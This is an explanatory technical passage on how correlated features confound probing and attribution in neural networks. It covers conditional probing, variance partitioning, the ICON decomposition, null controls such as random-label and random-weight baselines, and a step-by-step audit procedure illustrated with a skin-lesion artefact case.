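More data cannot separate an attribute from a class unless some examples break the correlation between them. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses two image datasets in which an irrelevant attribute matches the class in 98% of training images. If the classes are balanced, 1,000 such images separate the attribute from the class about as well as 78 uncorrelated images would. The paper also uses a dataset of tissue samples in which the correlation is 100%, so those images cannot separate the two at all.

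The rare examples that break a correlation are also needed for fitting, tuning and testing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a shortcut. They kept the correlation in the validation data, as would happen in practice, and found that it contained too few exceptions to choose models and settings reliably. If a classifier gets eight of ten exceptions right, the standard error of its accuracy on them is 13 percentage points.

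### What do the activations add to a known correlate?

When new inputs are unavailable, a researcher can at least control for the correlate in the analysis. A common approach is to train one probe on the activations h and another on a baseline B, such as the identity of the current word, and subtract the baseline score from the activation score. This can mislead if h and B contain different information. Suppose a layer represents parts of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on that layer would do worse than one that looks up each word's usual part of speech, even though the layer contains information about ambiguous words that the lookup lacks.

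Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the baseline to both probes:

performance(B and h) − performance(B alone)

The difference measures what the activations add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues tested this on ELMo, an early language model with a word-embedding layer followed by two layers that use context. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word embeddings already supplied.

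The distinction also matters for the earlier comparison between Othello-GPT's activations and a record of disc placements. The record scored slightly higher for the labels black, white and empty, but the activations might still contain something the record lacks, and only a conditional probe would show it.

The label "A4 is legal" would be the baseline for separating emptiness from legality. If the network represented only legality, its activations would not predict whether A4 is empty any better than this label does. Any improvement would have to come from positions where A4 is not legal, because A4 is always empty when it is legal.

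Conditional probing depends on an accurate label for the correlate. Suppose a network represents only sentiment, and a researcher probes for truthfulness with noisy human ratings of sentiment as the baseline. If truthfulness correlates with sentiment, adding the activations will improve the prediction because they measure sentiment better than the ratings do. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network represents truthfulness too. Even with perfect labels, a positive result shows only that the activations contain information about a feature beyond what its correlate provides, and the network may not use that information.

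### Unique and shared variance

Variance partitioning asks a similar question about the encoding regression, in which features predict activations. Let R²(A) be the share of variance that a set of features A explains, and R²(A, B) the share that A and B explain together. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) uses the standard formulas:

unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

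shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

Suppose a network represents b but not l, their correlation is 0.9, and b explains 50% of the variance in the activation. On its own, l would explain 40.5%. The unique share is 9.5% for b and zero for l, and the remaining 40.5% is shared. The unique share is correct for l but understates what b explains by a factor of 5.3, which is the variance inflation factor (VIF).

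The shared part is often large in real data. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts brain activity from features of the language model GPT-2 XL. At one layer, the features explain 9.2% of the variance. Of that, 52% is unique to semantic features and 28% is shared between categories. The paper suggests that the shared part reflects interactions between meaning and syntax, but correlation between the categories would produce it even if their effects were additive.

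The shared part can also be negative. If an activation equals b − l and the correlation is again 0.9, each feature alone explains only 5% of the variance, but together they explain all of it. Each feature's unique share is then 95%, and the shared part is −90%. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that this effect, known as suppression, can inflate the variance that seems unique to one model.

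### The ICON decomposition

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a way to divide the shared variance. Their method estimates how much of a layer's variance each feature explains, given the other labelled features and the outcome that the network predicts. It has two steps:

1. **Find correlated components.** Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the neurons with the largest possible covariance. It subtracts both components from the data and repeats, stopping when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
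2. **Assign the variance.** For each pair, the method ranks the labels by their squared weights and enters them in that order into a regression that predicts the neural component. Each label gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the labels ahead of it.

The credits for all pairs and the unexplained share add up to 100% of the layer's variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not determine how to split shared variance, and call their rule "an explicit allocation convention".

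They first tested ICON on simulated images with 100 candidate features, of which only 15 influenced the image. Another 60 had correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 with one of those 15 but no effect of their own. The researchers trained 90 networks and computed each feature's true importance by varying it in the simulation. They then gave every method 500 images and 30 of the features. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated importance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

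| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (variance each feature explains alone) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique variance) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique variance) |

ICON clearly did better inside the network but had no advantage at the output. Its lead over unique variance also depended on sample size. One layer before the output, unique variance with about 5,000 images did as well as ICON with 500. This suggests that ICON's main advantage at that layer is that it gives more stable estimates from small samples, not that it can separate features that ordinary regression cannot.

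In the second test, Rane and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions that had no microscope artefact, then inserted an artificial microscope lens into some of the melanoma images used for the audit. As they inserted it more often, the correlation between the artefact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the training images did not contain the artefact, linear probes assigned it up to 12% of the total importance in the last two layers, while ICON assigned it less than 1% throughout.

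They also trained nine classifiers with the artefact in 10% to 90% of melanoma images. These classifiers were 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate on test images with the artefact than on clean ones. The importance ICON assigned to the artefact at the output rose with this gap, from about zero for the clean classifier to 43%.

### What ICON's convention can hide

Rane and colleagues measured the learned shortcut only on audit data where the artefact's correlation with melanoma was 0.30. They varied the correlation, to as high as 0.94, only for the clean classifier, for which a method that always favoured the disease would also give the right answer.

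The missing case is a classifier that has learned the shortcut, audited on data where the disease and the artefact are highly correlated. Suppose its melanoma score is M + 0.5A, where M is the disease, A is the artefact and both have variance 1. At a correlation of 0.30, ICON's rule attributes 15% of the variance in the score to the artefact. At 0.94 it attributes only 1.3%, although the artefact still has half the effect of the disease. An attribution near 1% on highly correlated data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use the artefact. A joint regression would recover both effects if the sample were large enough.

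The rule can also favour a feature that the network does not use. Suppose a neuron adds up two independent properties of a lesion, and the diagnosis has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The neuron's covariance is 1.4 with the diagnosis but only 1 with each property, so the rule selects the diagnosis first and assigns it 98% of the variance, leaving 2% for the two true causes. In a large sample, a regression on all three would correctly give the diagnosis a coefficient of zero. The simulation was unlikely to expose this problem, because each false correlate was correlated with only one true cause, at 0.6 or less.

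Rane and colleagues recommend checking ICON's results with other tests, and their two brain-scan studies show what such checks can add. In one study, a network was 60.0% accurate at distinguishing frequent binge drinkers from people who never binge, and ICON identified sex as the main feature in its final layer. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in these data, so guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time. When they retrained the network on data where sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This is good evidence that most of the signal in the original data came from sex, though testing the original network on men and women separately would be a more direct test.

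The other network predicted people's ages. Rane and colleagues examined eight features that either ICON or a linear probe had ranked highly. For six of them, they built test sets in which the feature was uncorrelated with age. The average prediction error on these sets differed by at most 0.069 years from the error on matched sets that kept the correlation, and none of the differences was significant. They could not build such a set for employment status, the probe's top feature after age, because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

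They also used a conditional independence test. It takes the parts of the feature and the network's prediction that age and the other seven features can't predict, then checks whether those parts are correlated. This resembles the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell calculation with more flexible regressions. The three features that passed were the ones ICON had ranked highest after age.

### Null controls

Other checks test whether a method would give an impressive result even if there were nothing to find. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control its selectivity. On ELMo activations, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate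 on real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random ones. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe can succeed by memorising each word's label. The objection is fair if selectivity is meant to measure linguistic knowledge, but the control still shows how much a probe can memorise.

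A different control replaces the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take their title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues found that probes can similarly predict the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with random weights. They propose applying the same method to many randomly initialised copies of a network. If m of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

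(m + 1)/(B + 1)

One study compared probes on a trained BERT, an early language model, with probes on 20 random copies of it. Sentiment probes on the trained model did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes did significantly better on the trained model only in the middle layers. The test is not very powerful, because with 20 copies the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Random networks also preserve much of the information in the words themselves. The sentiment probes therefore give no clear evidence that training created the sentiment information, but they don't show that it is absent either.

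Null controls can show how much of a published score is achievable without meaningful labels. Noël rebuilt a published evaluation-awareness direction after randomly flipping the signs of the differences between paired prompts, which removes the meaning of the labels. The resulting directions still reached 70–116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score is the best result over all layers, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

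Neither control can detect confounding between two features that can both be read from the network's activations. In the earlier case, the network represents only l, but a probe for the correlated feature b is still right about 95% of the time. The probe would do no better than chance on random labels or on a random network that did not make l readable. It would pass both controls easily, although the network does not represent b, because the controls test whether the activations contain any signal related to the label, and l is such a signal.

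A control can test whether a probe relies only on a specific correlate if it preserves that correlate's link to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves their link to position and breaks their other links. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The probes must therefore use something besides position, though it could be another, untested correlate.

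### A procedure for an auditor

These checks work best in roughly the following order, because the later ones are hard to interpret without the earlier ones:

1. **List plausible correlates.** Try to predict the label from simple surface properties. Noël could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993 by counting words, and the most telling words included "choice" and "choices". It also helps to study a probe's mistakes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) deliberately trains vectors to detect features that merely accompany a concept, then compares them with the vector for the concept itself.
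2. **Report correlations and VIFs.** Pairwise correlations are not enough. In the earlier example, the diagnosis had a correlation of only 0.7 with each of two lesion properties, but its VIF was 50 because together they almost determined it.
3. **Check overlap.** Count the cases in every combination of features. If a combination is missing, collect or create examples, or state the assumption that replaces them.
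4. **Fit the features jointly.** Report each feature's coefficient and standard error, along with its unique variance and the variance it shares with others.
5. **Refit the model.** Use another penalty and resampled data, as in the studies of hallucination neurons. Resample the sources and wordings too. In Noël's experiment, the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all tasks, so resampling tasks alone would not have revealed how much the direction depended on the wording.
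6. **Break the correlation.** Test on data where the features are independent or their usual relation is reversed, and report accuracy separately for the cases where they disagree.
7. **Intervene on each feature.** Change the inputs where possible, then edit the activations along each estimated direction.
8. **Report the remaining explanations.** List every account that fits all the results, and describe an observation that would distinguish between them.

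In the microscope case, the artefact's most important correlate is melanoma. When their correlation is 0.94, each has a VIF of at least 8.6. The overlap check reveals a more serious problem. Rane and colleagues inserted the lens only into melanoma images, so, as in the earlier example with rulers, a joint regression can separate the two features only by assuming that their effects are additive.

The researchers control the artefact, so they could easily fix this by showing the classifier every photograph with and without the lens. The difference in the melanoma score within each pair is the effect of adding the lens to that photograph, and measuring it does not require a concept vector. The pairs also include all four combinations of lens and disease, and the two are uncorrelated. A regression on the pairs' activations could estimate the artefact's direction, and the auditor could then edit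 the activations along it to see whether the score changes by the same amount as when the lens is added.

If adding the lens never changes the score, the classifier does not rely on it in these images, even if a probe can detect it. If the score does change, there are at least two possible explanations. The classifier may treat the lens as a sign of melanoma, or the lens may hide skin that the classifier would otherwise use. Covering the same area with a plain patch would help distinguish them. The second explanation could apply even to the clean classifier, because a network can respond to an object that was absent from its training data.
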